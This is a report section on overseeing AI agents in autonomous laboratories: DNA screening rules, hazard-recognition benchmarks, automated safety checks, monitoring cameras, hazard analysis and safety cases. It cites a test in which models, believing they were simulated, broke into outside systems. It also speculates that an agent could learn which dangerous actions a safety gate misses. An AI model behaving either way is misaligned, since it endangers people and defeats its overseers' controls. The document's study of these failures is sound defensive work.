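Congress could require all DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 and which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to impose this requirement. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two.

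Britain and the European Union rely on a similar mixture. Britain's DNA screening guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission has put screening into a biotechnology bill, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), but the bill is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Laws in both places already require laboratories to assess the risks before contained work with genetically modified microorganisms, and Britain also requires them to tell the government if they hold certain dangerous pathogens. Much of AutoDNA's published work would probably fall outside the rules on modified organisms, because DNA in a tube is not an organism.

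| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Select Agent Program | Any laboratory that holds listed pathogens or toxins | In force |
| US NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | DNA suppliers, whoever the customer is | Not law |
| UK screening guidance | Nobody; it advises DNA suppliers and users | Voluntary |
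| UK and EU rules on contained use | Laboratories that work with genetically modified microorganisms | In force |
| EU biotechnology proposal | DNA suppliers, if adopted | Proposal |

### Harmless steps, slow reviews and lax competitors

A reviewer who sees one reagent or one reaction at a time may approve every step of a harmful project. Reviewing the project as a whole addresses this, and software can help. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a hackathon prototype that reads a cloud laboratory protocol, maps how its steps connect and checks the whole workflow against a set of rules. It covers chemical safety, hazardous waste and shipping as well as biosecurity, so it might also catch honest mistakes. The prototype is one person's proof of concept, so it shows that the approach is possible but not how well it would work on real orders.

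Even a good review of one project can't show what the same customer is doing at other laboratories. Laboratories could share information, but customers don't want competitors to learn about their research. Under NSTM-6, flagged DNA orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, which addresses part of this problem. An order that nobody flags stays with the supplier, so this helps only if some part of the project looks suspicious.

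Scientists also worry about delay. Suppose a cloud laboratory receives 10,000 harmless orders a year and its screen wrongly flags 2% of them. If a specialist needs two hours to clear each flagged order, the 200 false alarms take 400 hours, about a fifth of a full-time job. The other 9,800 orders go straight through, and the extra staff time seems modest for a laboratory with the budget for robots.

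False alarms are more disruptive for an agent that submits many rounds of experiments. If the laboratory screens 40 rounds separately and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the campaign has a 55% chance of stopping at least once. A stop at midnight on a Friday could delay the work until Monday. This is another reason to approve a whole campaign at once.

People who work on DNA screening take the burden on legitimate customers seriously. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization. They want more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want genetic material to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get, so a screen that drove those customers away would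 fail by their standard even if it caught many dangerous orders.

The hardest objection is that screening puts strict laboratories at a competitive disadvantage. They have to pay reviewers and make customers wait, so a lax laboratory can charge less and serve customers immediately. The people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to choose the lax one. NTI notes that NSTM-6 acknowledges this problem among DNA suppliers, where responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

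A law that covered every supplier would remove that advantage within one country, and major American DNA companies support one. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could persuade foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. This would work only for suppliers that want American customers.

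Cloud laboratories have no equivalent law to extend, but there are fewer of them to persuade. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that people have greatly exaggerated their number, and that biosecurity advocates will lose allies if they raise alarms without evidence. That is a fair warning against heavy rules for a small industry. But because the industry is small, a handful of companies could agree on common checks now, before they have many competitors who would profit from refusing.

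## How well AI models and the checks around them stop unsafe actions

Screening, human approval and enforced limits all depend on someone or something recognizing a dangerous action in time. People often fail at this, especially when a machine has worked well for months. AI models and automatic checks don't get bored, so they could take over some of the monitoring if they recognize hazards well enough. Researchers have started to measure how well they do, mostly in simulations or with fairly harmless liquids.

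### Whether models recognize laboratory hazards

A model can answer many questions about laboratory safety correctly and still fail to recognize a hazard in a specific situation. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) mainly tests safety knowledge. It has 3,128 questions, some with pictures, and cites official guidance on equipment such as centrifuges and fume hoods, but it does not require the model to plan a robot's next action.

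Sun, Chi and colleagues added that step in *LABSHIELD* (March 2026). They used a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists to photograph real scenes at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. They then chose 164 tasks, from grasping one object to carrying things between areas, and assigned each to one of four risk levels. At the lowest level the robot may go ahead by itself, at the second it should check its work, at the third it should stop and alert someone, and at the highest it should refuse.

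Each model answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. It also took an open-ended test, in which it had to list what was unsafe, explain the hazard, judge how serious it was and write a plan. People with relevant training took the same tests for comparison.

| Who took the test | Multiple-choice score | Open test, overall score | Plans that matched the experts' | High-risk tasks rated too low |
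|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 85.4% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 42.1% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 41.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 32.9% | 28.6% |

On average, the models scored 32 points lower on the open test than on the multiple-choice questions. The two scores measure different things, but the trained people lost fewer than five points, so the stricter scoring can't explain most of the models' drop. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice scores but were almost ten points apart on the open test, so a laboratory that chose its planner by multiple-choice scores could easily choose the wrong one.

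The overall score is an average of ten measures, some of which matter more for safety than others. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors on the experts' list, but more than half of the factors it named weren't on that list. Those extra warnings lowered its score, although a laboratory might accept them. The last column is more worrying, because it shows that GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk of about a third of the high-risk tasks, the ones in which the robot should stop or refuse.

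Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade every plan on whether it was workable and safe. GPT-5.2's plans scored 86.6%, almost the same as the 88.4% for people's plans, yet only half of GPT-5.2's plans matched the experts'. A plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, so the true figure for GPT-5.2 is probably between half and 86.6%. But a laboratory that uses one language model to approve another's plans should expect lenient grading.

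Some of the failures occurred because the models concentrated on solid, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware. Sharper pictures helped, and close views from the wrist cameras were better than distant ones for judging small hazards. Removing the written safety rules from the prompt made performance much worse. A laboratory can therefore improve a model's judgment with better cameras and clear rules, without waiting for a better model.

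*From Sensing to Reasoning* (2025) tested models on routine tasks, impossible actions, malicious instructions and pictures of laboratory setups. No model got more than 80% right overall. The GPT models spotted transparent vessels well, so whether a model misses glass may depend on the pictures. In several scenarios, open models small enough to run on a laboratory's own computer matched or beat the GPT models.

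These scores are already old, and newer models probably score higher. The overall score rose by 12 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about a year and a half later. However, GPT-5.2 underrated high-risk tasks slightly more often than GPT-4o did, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that a generally better model is better at recognizing high risk, which is the judgment that matters most.

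More recent benchmarks are closer to laboratory work. *Labference* (October 2026) tests whether a robot's next action suits what actually happened. A robot that drops a vial and carries on lacks this skill. *ChemTriage* (November 2026) is about using language models to review chemical synthesis plans before anyone runs them.

### When a model believes the laboratory is simulated

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes tests in which its models were told they were in a simulation, although a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside systems.

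The same mistake could happen in a laboratory whose digital twin and real equipment accept the same commands. The University of Toronto system in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* has a setting that replaces the instrument with a simulator and leaves the agent, its tools and its checks unchanged, which makes the tests realistic. But if somebody chose the wrong setting, an agent that had been told it was practicing would be operating real equipment. In Toronto that would waste a tiny amount of sample, whereas in a laboratory with a reactor, an agent might try a risky feed rate on the real equipment to see what the simulator predicts.

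Telling the agent whether it is working in a simulator or on real equipment would help, but people make configuration mistakes, and the agent may not believe what it is told. It is safer to use safeguards that don't depend on what the agent believes. The simulator should have no connection to the real equipment and no password that works on it, and the real equipment should apply its limits to every command, including those the agent thinks are practice.

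### Turning written rules into automatic checks

Most laboratory safety rules are in manuals that a robot's controller can't use. *LabGuard* describes software that turns them into automatic checks. For example, a rule might forbid mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), which together release chlorine gas. A language model converts the rule into a form that lists the two substances, the actions the rule covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to test, how serious a violation is and what to do about one. Ordinary software then makes a check from the form. When the robot is about to pour, the check looks up what the destination already contains and allows, changes or blocks the action.

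The language model only translates rules into checks, and it does this before the run so that people can inspect the translations first. The developers reworded 203 rules from sources such as safety manuals and chemical hazard statements to make 812 training examples. They then tested the model on rules from sources not used in training and ran the resulting checks on a simulated robot.

| How the software translated the rules | Runs with an unsafe event | False interventions | Tasks completed |
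|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern matching | 34.2% | 8.3% | 72.4% |
| Language model without special training | 39.5% | 11.3% | 69.7% |
| Full LabGuard version | 23.8% | 6.2% | 81.2% |

The drop from 39.5% to 23.8% measures the benefit of translating the rules better, not the benefit of having checks, because the robot had checks in both cases. The untrained language model did worse than simple pattern matching, so a laboratory shouldn't paste its safety manual into a chatbot and use the output as is.

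Even the full version matched the experts' exact condition for only 23% of the rules. That figure slightly understates its accuracy, because the scoring can treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. The developers argue that knowing when a rule applies matters more, and their software did much better at that. Their argument is reasonable for a rule about two chemicals that must never come into contact, but a temperature check that runs at the right moment with the wrong limit could lead to real harm.

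A second test used 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged seven of the 30 safe ones. With rules that people had translated correctly, the same software caught 54. Better translation couldn't fix the other 16 misses, because those scenarios needed kinds of check that the software didn't have, such as one that tracks a reaction giving off heat. Without that check, it can miss runaway reactions, which are among the main reasons to want automatic limits.

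The developers also tried a pouring task designed to go wrong. The full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and raised the robot's completion rate from 10% to 40%. The part that restricts the robot's movements helped more than any other single part, including the one that checks the chemistry. This movement restriction resembles a control barrier function but has no mathematical guarantee. In the main text, the developers call the scoring independent of the safety software, but in the appendix they describe a scorer built from the same kind of checks. If the appendix is correct, the scorer would miss any hazard that the checks don't cover.

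### A camera on a pipetting robot

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on a physical robot, the Opentrons OT-2. The robot is popular in university laboratories because it is cheap, but it has no sensor to detect whether it has picked up liquid. The paper's software checks the robot's program before a run and monitors the pipette during it.

In the first check, a language model reads the program alongside 22 written rules. One rule requires a fresh tip between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. Setty and colleagues collected 24 programs and planted an error in 13 of them. All five language models they tested caught all 13. The models also found a genuine error in two of the 11 supposedly correct programs, which came from the manufacturer's tutorials.

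The models caught the 13 errors even without the rules, but they also flagged three to eight correct programs, compared with one to three when they had the rules. Pattern matching without a language model missed five errors. Every planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the test can't show how the software would handle a mistake nobody had thought of. The rules are also mostly about getting valid results, so a program could satisfy all 22 and still make something toxic.

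The second check uses an ordinary webcam. Software takes four pictures of the tip as the robot fills and empties it, and compares them with pictures of normal pipetting. If they look unusual, a vision model (here Claude Opus 4.7) examines them and decides whether to pause the robot. In a more expensive setting, the vision model examines every well after the first few. Setty and colleagues planted each fault five times:

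| Planted fault | Caught under the default setting | Caught when the vision model examined every well |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | Not run separately |
| Red dye left in the tip | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Yellow dye left in the tip | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Water left in the tip | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No red dye drawn up | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Water is hard to detect because a clear liquid in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side. This would be a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory, since most common acids and solvents are also clear. Setty and colleagues suggest photographing the plate from above after the run to measure how much liquid arrived. A balance or a pressure sensor would avoid the problem, and more expensive pipetting robots already monitor pressure.

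Using the vision model more often did not always help. An empty tip after dispensing looks the same whether the robot delivered the liquid or never picked it up, and the vision model tended to classify the step as successful. The simpler comparison sometimes did better because it also used the picture taken when the tip should have been full.

The robot halted about 13 seconds after the failed step, on average. Collecting the pictures took four seconds, and the vision model took five and a half. For the rest of the time, the robot was still running to a point in its program where it could pause. If a program uses the same tip for several wells, the robot may contaminate the next well before it stops.

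Whether 13 seconds is fast enough depends on the hazard. The hypothetical reactor with the 80°C limit, starting at 70°C and fed at 5 mL per minute, would warm by less than 2°C in that time. Flash Joule heating could finish thousands of times in the same period. A camera and a vision model can save a plate of samples and perhaps prevent a slow accident, but fast processes need an interlock.

### What blocked actions and alarms can measure

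Counts of blocked actions are hard to interpret. *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a robot arm to adjust the acidity of solutions. Before each action, a safety gate checks that the command is complete, fits the stage of the experiment and is physically possible. For example, the gate stops the arm from reaching for the pH meter while still holding a test tube. After each run, the agent saves lessons for the next one, including what the gate blocked and why.

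Wang and colleagues report that this memory reduced blocked actions by 60% compared with a standard agent. The figure comes from running each system once with each of three language models. The standard agent had five blocked actions in total, and the system with the memory had two. Their own system without the memory had 18, but 15 of those came from a single run.

The simplest agent they tested also had only two blocked actions, and it failed the task all three times. So a low count can mean that an agent has learned to make better proposals, or that it gave up early. Nobody planted hazards to test the gate, so a low count could also mean that the gate missed unsafe actions. An agent that learns from a gate's refusals might even learn which dangerous actions the gate doesn't block. There is no sign that this happened here, but planting hazards would be a good way to check.

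The memory did make the agent more efficient. It reached the right acidity in about 13 minutes on average, compared with 26 for the standard agent, and it added liquid fewer times. In a separate pouring test with water, sugar solution and olive oil, 41 of 43 pours were within 0.2 grams of the target. The robot weighed the liquid as it poured, so it could pour clear liquids accurately.

*Chemist Eye* (2026) monitors the people and the room instead of the experiment. It uses cameras, some of them thermal, to detect fires, missing protective equipment and workers who may have had an accident. On data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, it scored 88% on spotting possible hazards and 95% on deciding what to do. Such monitoring would be useful when someone comes in alone at night to clear a jam. But a monitor that misses even a few fires should only supplement ordinary smoke detectors.

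### A night alone with a real instrument

The Toronto study gives the most detailed public account of how an agent and the checks around it operated on working equipment. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, was comparing oxidants for making an orange dye. People mixed the 28 samples by hand, and the agent chose which ones to inject into the instrument for analysis.

Every request to the instrument had to pass four checks:

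1. **In the agent's software.** Is the request complete, has the researcher switched on the agent's permission to act, is the emergency stop off, and does the request fit the approved limits and method?
2. **In the laboratory's records.** Does the user have access to this project, and does the sample exist?
3. **At the instrument's computer.** Is the instrument free, is there room in the queue, and is the method on the approved list?
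4. **Just after submission.** Did the run actually start?

The agent used its tools 465 times in the main campaign, and the checks refused or delayed 12 requests:

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not yet have permission to act | 1 | An injection before the researcher allowed it |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
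| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sets of jobs competing for one machine |
| The agent kept repeating an identical request | 3 | An endless loop |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 | Using up the injection limit twice on one sample |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

The most reassuring of the 12 refusals was the only one for lack of permission. The agent posted the request where the researcher could see it and waited for permission, rather than looking for another way to the instrument. The other 11 refusals were about duplicates and scheduling, and none of the 12 stopped anything that could have hurt someone. Dividing 12 by the agent's 465 tool calls wouldn't give an error rate, because many of those calls only read files or analyzed data.

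The agent's longest stretch without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 samples and analyzed 16 results. The checks refused nothing in that time, as all 12 refusals had come earlier, in the first 52 minutes of the run. The agent never requested an unapproved method or went over its injection limit, so the night shows that it could work alone within its limits, but not that the checks would have stopped an agent that tried to exceed them.

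That limit was also easier to change than it looked. The researcher had approved 20 injections, but about 20 minutes later asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went straight into the campaign's record, outside the approval process. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, but another 12 took place outside it and didn't count towards the limit.

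A sensible researcher made this change for a harmless reason, and safeguards usually start to erode this way. If people have no proper way to change a limit, they will work around it. The remedy is to let researchers amend a campaign through the approval screen and to stop every other program and account from writing to that record. For serious hazards, a physical limit such as a 30 mL feed bottle is better still, because editing a database can't change how much the bottle holds.

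The emergency stop remains untested because nobody needed it during the campaign. It blocks new requests but allows any injection already in progress to finish. That is fine for this instrument but would not be enough for a reactor.

The Toronto team says its four checks cover operational risks, not chemical hazards. If a researcher approved a campaign on an explosive mixture, each request could still pass all four. The team suggests adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess the hazards before anyone approves the limits.

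The team later replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns to test the agent under different limits on injections. The agent found the best sample in every campaign that allowed eight or more injections, usually at about the seventh. But in the one campaign that allowed all 28, it worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best sample until the 21st. If this holds up in more tests, a tight limit would reduce the number of hazardous runs without making the results much worse.

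### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Each of these percentages counts something different, so a monitor with 88% is not necessarily better than one with 59%. LABSHIELD's 33% is a share of high-risk scenes that a model underrated, LabGuard's 23.8% is a share of simulated runs, and LabEvolver's 60% is a reduction in blocked proposals. None is the chance that an experiment will hurt someone. To estimate that, a laboratory would also need to know how often its equipment gets into a dangerous state, how much harm could follow, and whether its other protections would fail at the same time.

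The same check can score very differently depending on how common faults are. In stored recordings from the pipetting robot, the picture comparison flagged 23 of 36 faulty wells and six of ten normal ones, so 79% of its 29 warnings were correct. But Setty and colleagues had made most of those wells faulty on purpose. If only one well in 100 were faulty in daily use, then among 1,000 wells the comparison would correctly flag about six of the ten faulty ones and wrongly flag about 594 of the 990 normal ones. Only about 1% of its warnings would be correct.

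The live system used a different threshold and sent only about 16% of wells to the vision model, so the real figure would be better. It would still depend heavily on how often the robot fails, which a test with planted faults can't measure.

The tests were also small. Setty and colleagues calculate that five catches in five attempts are consistent with a true catch rate of 57% to 100%. For water, where there were no catches in five attempts, they calculate a range of zero to 43%. The Toronto campaign used one plate, one instrument and one language model.

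The studies do agree that written rules help. They reduced false alarms in the pipetting study, and models in LABSHIELD did much worse without them. LabGuard caught 13 more unsafe scenarios when people had translated its rules correctly. So a laboratory with limited money should probably spend it on clear, well-tested rules before paying for a stronger model. It will also need protection against hazards that nobody wrote a rule for, but these experiments barely tested such protection.

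## What evidence would show that an autonomous laboratory is safe enough

Nobody can write a rule for a hazard they haven't thought of. Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants therefore search for hazards systematically before they choose protections, and then collect evidence that the protections work. They call this assurance.

Showing that an autonomous laboratory is safe enough starts with identifying the losses, the outcomes that the people affected refuse to accept. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* lists the main risks as toxic emissions, fires and explosions in chemistry and materials laboratories, and the release of a dangerous organism in biology laboratories. Autonomous laboratories usually handle small quantities, which limits the damage from most chemical accidents but offers less protection in biology, because an escaped organism can multiply.

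The engineers then look for hazards, which are states of the laboratory that could lead to a loss, such as a vessel too hot for its contents. They turn each hazard into a requirement, test whether the laboratory meets it, and argue in writing that the tests are good enough. After an accident or a near miss, they revise the analysis. The order matters because engineers who start with the tests will tend to test whatever is easiest.

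Evidence can show that a laboratory is likely to injure someone less than once in 1,000 years, but people still have to decide whether that is acceptable. An obvious standard is the accident rate when people do the same work by hand, but the data on that rate are poor. *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* (2021) reports that no authoritative database records laboratory accidents and near misses. It cites more than 260 accidents in American chemical laboratories since 2001, most of which injured or killed someone. Minor accidents are normally much more common than serious ones, so most minor ones probably went unrecorded.

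### Two ways to search for hazards

Chemical companies have long used the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. As the consultancy Primatech explains, the method is used to look for deviations from what the designers intended. A team divides a plant into sections and lists the variables that matter in each, such as flow, temperature and pressure. It then combines each variable with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a heated vessel, "more temperature" might lead the team to consider a stuck heater, and "no flow" a blocked coolant pipe.

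HAZOP works well when the intention is fixed. But if an agent chooses a new temperature for every run, a dangerous temperature may be the intended one. A HAZOP team can address this by treating the whole approved range as the intention and studying its extremes, but this is difficult when the agent writes its own steps.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas ask analysts to diagram who or what controls each part of a system and what information comes back. In a laboratory, a chemist might direct an agent, which directs the control software, which directs a heater. The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe, and why a person or program might give it.

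STPA treats safety as a property of the whole system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) says safety "cannot be derived from component reliability alone." For example, a heater and a pump can both work correctly and still cause an explosion if they start in the wrong order.

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with a method adapted from HAZOP while designing a robot that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system, rather than from broken parts. An AI agent in a laboratory can also misread the state of a machine, although laboratory robots work with fewer people.

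Stefanakos and colleagues warn that the HAZOP-style method depends on the analysts' imagination, and that its results lose value if the finished system differs from the design they studied. An autonomous laboratory changes often, so its staff would need to repeat the relevant parts of the analysis whenever they add an instrument or give the agent a new command. Using both methods makes sense for most laboratories, with HAZOP for the vessels and pipes and STPA for the agent and the software.

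### One command and its hazards

Take the hypothetical reactor with the feed pump and the 80°C limit again. Its reaction runs steadily at 70°C, so an agent normally sends the command "heat the vessel to 70°C" before the pump starts. STPA would examine that command in four ways:

| Problem with the command | How it could hurt someone | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent never sends it, but the pump starts anyway. Reagent collects in the cold vessel and reacts all at once when somebody warms it. | The pump must not run unless the vessel is between 65°C and 75°C. |
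| Wrong | The agent sends it to a sealed glass vessel of acetone, which boils at 56°C. Pressure builds up and the glass breaks. | The heater must reject any temperature above the limit for the vessel's contents, and stay off if the contents are unknown. |
| Mistimed | The heater starts before the stirrer. Part of the mixture overheats, and the reaction surges when the stirrer starts. | The heater must have no power until a sensor shows that the stirrer is turning. |
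| Wrong duration | The network fails and the heater never receives the instruction to stop. A by-product decomposes overnight and gives off gas. | Every heating command must have an end time, and a timer on the heater must enforce it without the network. |

A missing command is easy to overlook because a cold vessel seems safer than a hot one. A system that checks only the commands it receives would also never detect the omission.

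The last step is to ask why each problem might occur. For example, an agent might heat an unstirred vessel because the software recorded an instruction to start the stirrer, but the stirrer had jammed. The requirement therefore refers to a sensor, not to the software's record.

Staff can also test each requirement. They can disconnect the network during a run with water in the vessel and see whether the heater stops on time. They can also jam the stirrer and see whether the heater stays off.

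A sample heater specification from Zhang and colleagues shows what such an analysis can add. The specification allows any temperature from 4°C to 150°C and sets a minimum hold time of zero but no maximum. It is only an illustration, but its range checks would allow both the acetone command and leaving a vessel hot all night.

The handbook tells analysts to keep a dangerous command on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail or not suit the situation. It also describes the four types of unsafe command as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command belongs to one of them. A team could still fill in the whole table without thinking of every situation in which a command is unsafe, such as one involving acetone if the team has no chemist.

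### How protections multiply

After a HAZOP, chemical companies often estimate how frequently a hazard would get past every safeguard. They call this a layers-of-protection analysis.

Suppose a laboratory does 10,000 runs a year, and its agent proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 runs. That makes 10 dangerous commands a year. An AI reviewer reads each plan and misses one dangerous command in 10. A safety kernel, the small program that checks commands against limits, misses one in 100. A cut-off switch on the equipment fails one time in 100. If the three protections fail independently, then

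10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.0001 harmful events a year

or one every 10,000 years. The result is very sensitive to the word "independently":

| What the protections share | Harmful events a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| A thermometer that causes a tenth of the kernel's and the switch's failures | 0.0011 | 900 years |
| A thermometer that causes all of those failures | 0.01 | 100 years |
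| One AI model writes and reviews the plan, and never notices its own mistakes | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| The same model also sets the kernel's limits, with the same mistakes | 0.1 | 10 years |
| The same model also sets the switch's limit | 10 | 5 weeks |

Even a fairly reliable thermometer can make the kernel and the switch much more likely to fail together. If it causes a tenth of each one's failures, it disables both one time in 1,000, while unrelated faults would disable both only about one time in 12,000.

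The AI model is a more serious problem because the same mistake can pass through every layer. If the model wrongly predicts that a by-product is stable at 90°C, it may write a plan that heats the mixture to 90°C, approve the plan, and set the kernel to allow that temperature. The kernel would then enforce the wrong limit even if it worked as designed. A laboratory can prevent this by giving the switch its own thermometer and having a chemist set the switch's limit from measurements.

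The other numbers are also uncertain. GPT-5.2 underrated the risk of about a third of the high-risk tasks in LABSHIELD. A reviewer that missed a third of dangerous commands would raise the first figure in the table to about 0.0003. The calculation covers only commands that the agent sends, so commands it fails to send, blocked pipes and staff who open a vessel too early need separate calculations.

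Process plants have had layered protections for decades, including ordinary controls, alarms and automatic shutdown systems. Rodriguez and Díaz Moreno point out in *Stpa* that these plants still have accidents. The calculation is most useful for comparing designs and finding shared weaknesses, and a laboratory shouldn't present its result of 0.0001 as a measurement.

### What a clean record can prove

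*Safe-SDL* uses a simpler kind of evidence, giving software more autonomy after hundreds of operations without incident. According to the paper, such a record would statistically validate claims about safety.

Statisticians have a quick way to check this, called the rule of three. If each run has a probability p of failing, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 runs, that rate is close to

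3 ÷ number of runs without a failure

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. OpenAI and Ginkgo tested about 36,000 mixtures. At a 1% failure rate, that many runs would include about 360 failures. The true rate might be far lower, but 300 runs aren't enough to establish that.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 10,000 runs a year |
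|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 11 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 30,000 years |

The last row is the rate that the layers calculation gives for fully independent protections. No laboratory will ever confirm that rate by counting accidents. Even for the 1 in 100,000 target, a single failure would raise the number of runs needed to confirm it from 300,000 to about 474,000.

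Runs are also easy to overcount. OpenAI and Ginkgo's 36,000 mixtures were on 580 plates, and all the wells on a plate pass through the same machines together. If one fault can affect a whole plate, 580 is the better count. A clean record would then rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 190, not 1 in 12,000. Zhang and colleagues avoid this mistake in their proposed tests by counting each task from start to finish and grouping tasks that share a batch.

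A record built under supervision can also overstate how safe the laboratory would be without it, since some runs may end safely only because a person stepped in. The laboratory should count each of those runs as a failure of the automation.

The greatest weakness of a clean record is that the protections may never have been tested. If the agent proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 runs on average, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs include no dangerous command. In that case, the record would be just as clean with the safety kernel disconnected. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that accident-free operation "must be interpreted together with challenge coverage".

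So the laboratory should create the challenges itself. If staff plant 300 dangerous commands and the kernel stops all of them, then by the rule of three it probably misses no more than 1% of commands like those. Staff could get this figure, which is required for the layers calculation, in weeks, with water in the vessels. They should also sabotage the parts that the protections share. For example, they could make the thermometer report a constant 70°C while the vessel gets hotter, and see whether anything stops the heater.

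Planted faults have to resemble real ones, and engineers tend to plant the faults they already know about. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests using an adversarial AI system to look for dangerous conditions and ways a laboratory might fail. Such a system could find faults the designers missed, as long as it doesn't use the same model as the agent.

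None of this evidence transfers automatically to a new kind of experiment. The rule of three assumes that future runs resemble past ones, but an autonomous laboratory exists to try new things. Three hundred clean runs with food coloring are almost no evidence that the laboratory can safely run a reaction that can explode. Past runs are also weaker evidence after the AI model is updated, because the new version may make different mistakes. Physical limits such as the 30 mL feed bottle transfer better, once a chemist has measured how much heat the new reagent could release.

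*Safe-SDL*'s suggestion is reasonable where a failure would only spoil a plate, and a few hundred runs will expose most faults that happen often. But that many runs can't justify letting software run a potentially lethal reaction unsupervised.

### Putting the argument in one place

A safety case brings all this evidence together to support a specific claim. "Our laboratory is safe" is too vague to test. A better claim is that the laboratory can run a listed set of reactions overnight, with at most 30 mL of reagent and nobody in the room. To support it, the laboratory might argue that:

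- chemists and engineers searched for hazards with suitable methods, and the case lists what they found
- the vessel can't pass 80°C even if all the software fails, as heat measurements and tests of the cut-off switch show
- the protections don't share a sensor, a power supply or an AI model
- the agent can't change its own limits, and people who tried to make it do so failed
- anyone who comes in to clear a jam can stop the robots and find out what is in each vessel
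- staff will notice if any of these statements stops being true

A good safety case also includes the evidence against it. If the safety checks missed seven of the planted faults, reviewers need to know which ones and what the laboratory changed afterwards. The case should also list what would invalidate it, such as a new reagent, a new AI model or an unexplained fire.

*The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (2026) says that robots working unattended or alongside people require "formal safety cases and documented limits". It also says studies should report the error rate of each step, how the system failed and whether it recovered. This information would help other laboratories write their safety cases.

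Laboratories can build a safety case using existing methods. The University of York has published SACE, which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes as the first detailed process for creating a safety case for an autonomous system. A related York method, AMLAS, covers the parts of a system that use machine learning. York's more recent BIG argument combines the technical and social sides of AI safety in one case, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

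No autonomous laboratory appears to have published a complete safety case, though some may have private ones. Some groups have done parts of the work. Engineers have applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to mobile robots that carry chemicals in a small oil and gas laboratory. Zhang and colleagues have a detailed test plan, but they place safety certification outside the scope of their design.

### Standards a laboratory could borrow

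Several existing standards cover parts of an autonomous laboratory. Whether they bind it is a legal matter, but it can follow them voluntarily.

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, meaning protection that depends on electronics or software working when needed. It sorts safety functions into four levels. Among functions that rarely have to act, a level 1 function fails between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed, and a level 2 function between one in 100 and one in 1,000. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to chemical plants and similar industries.

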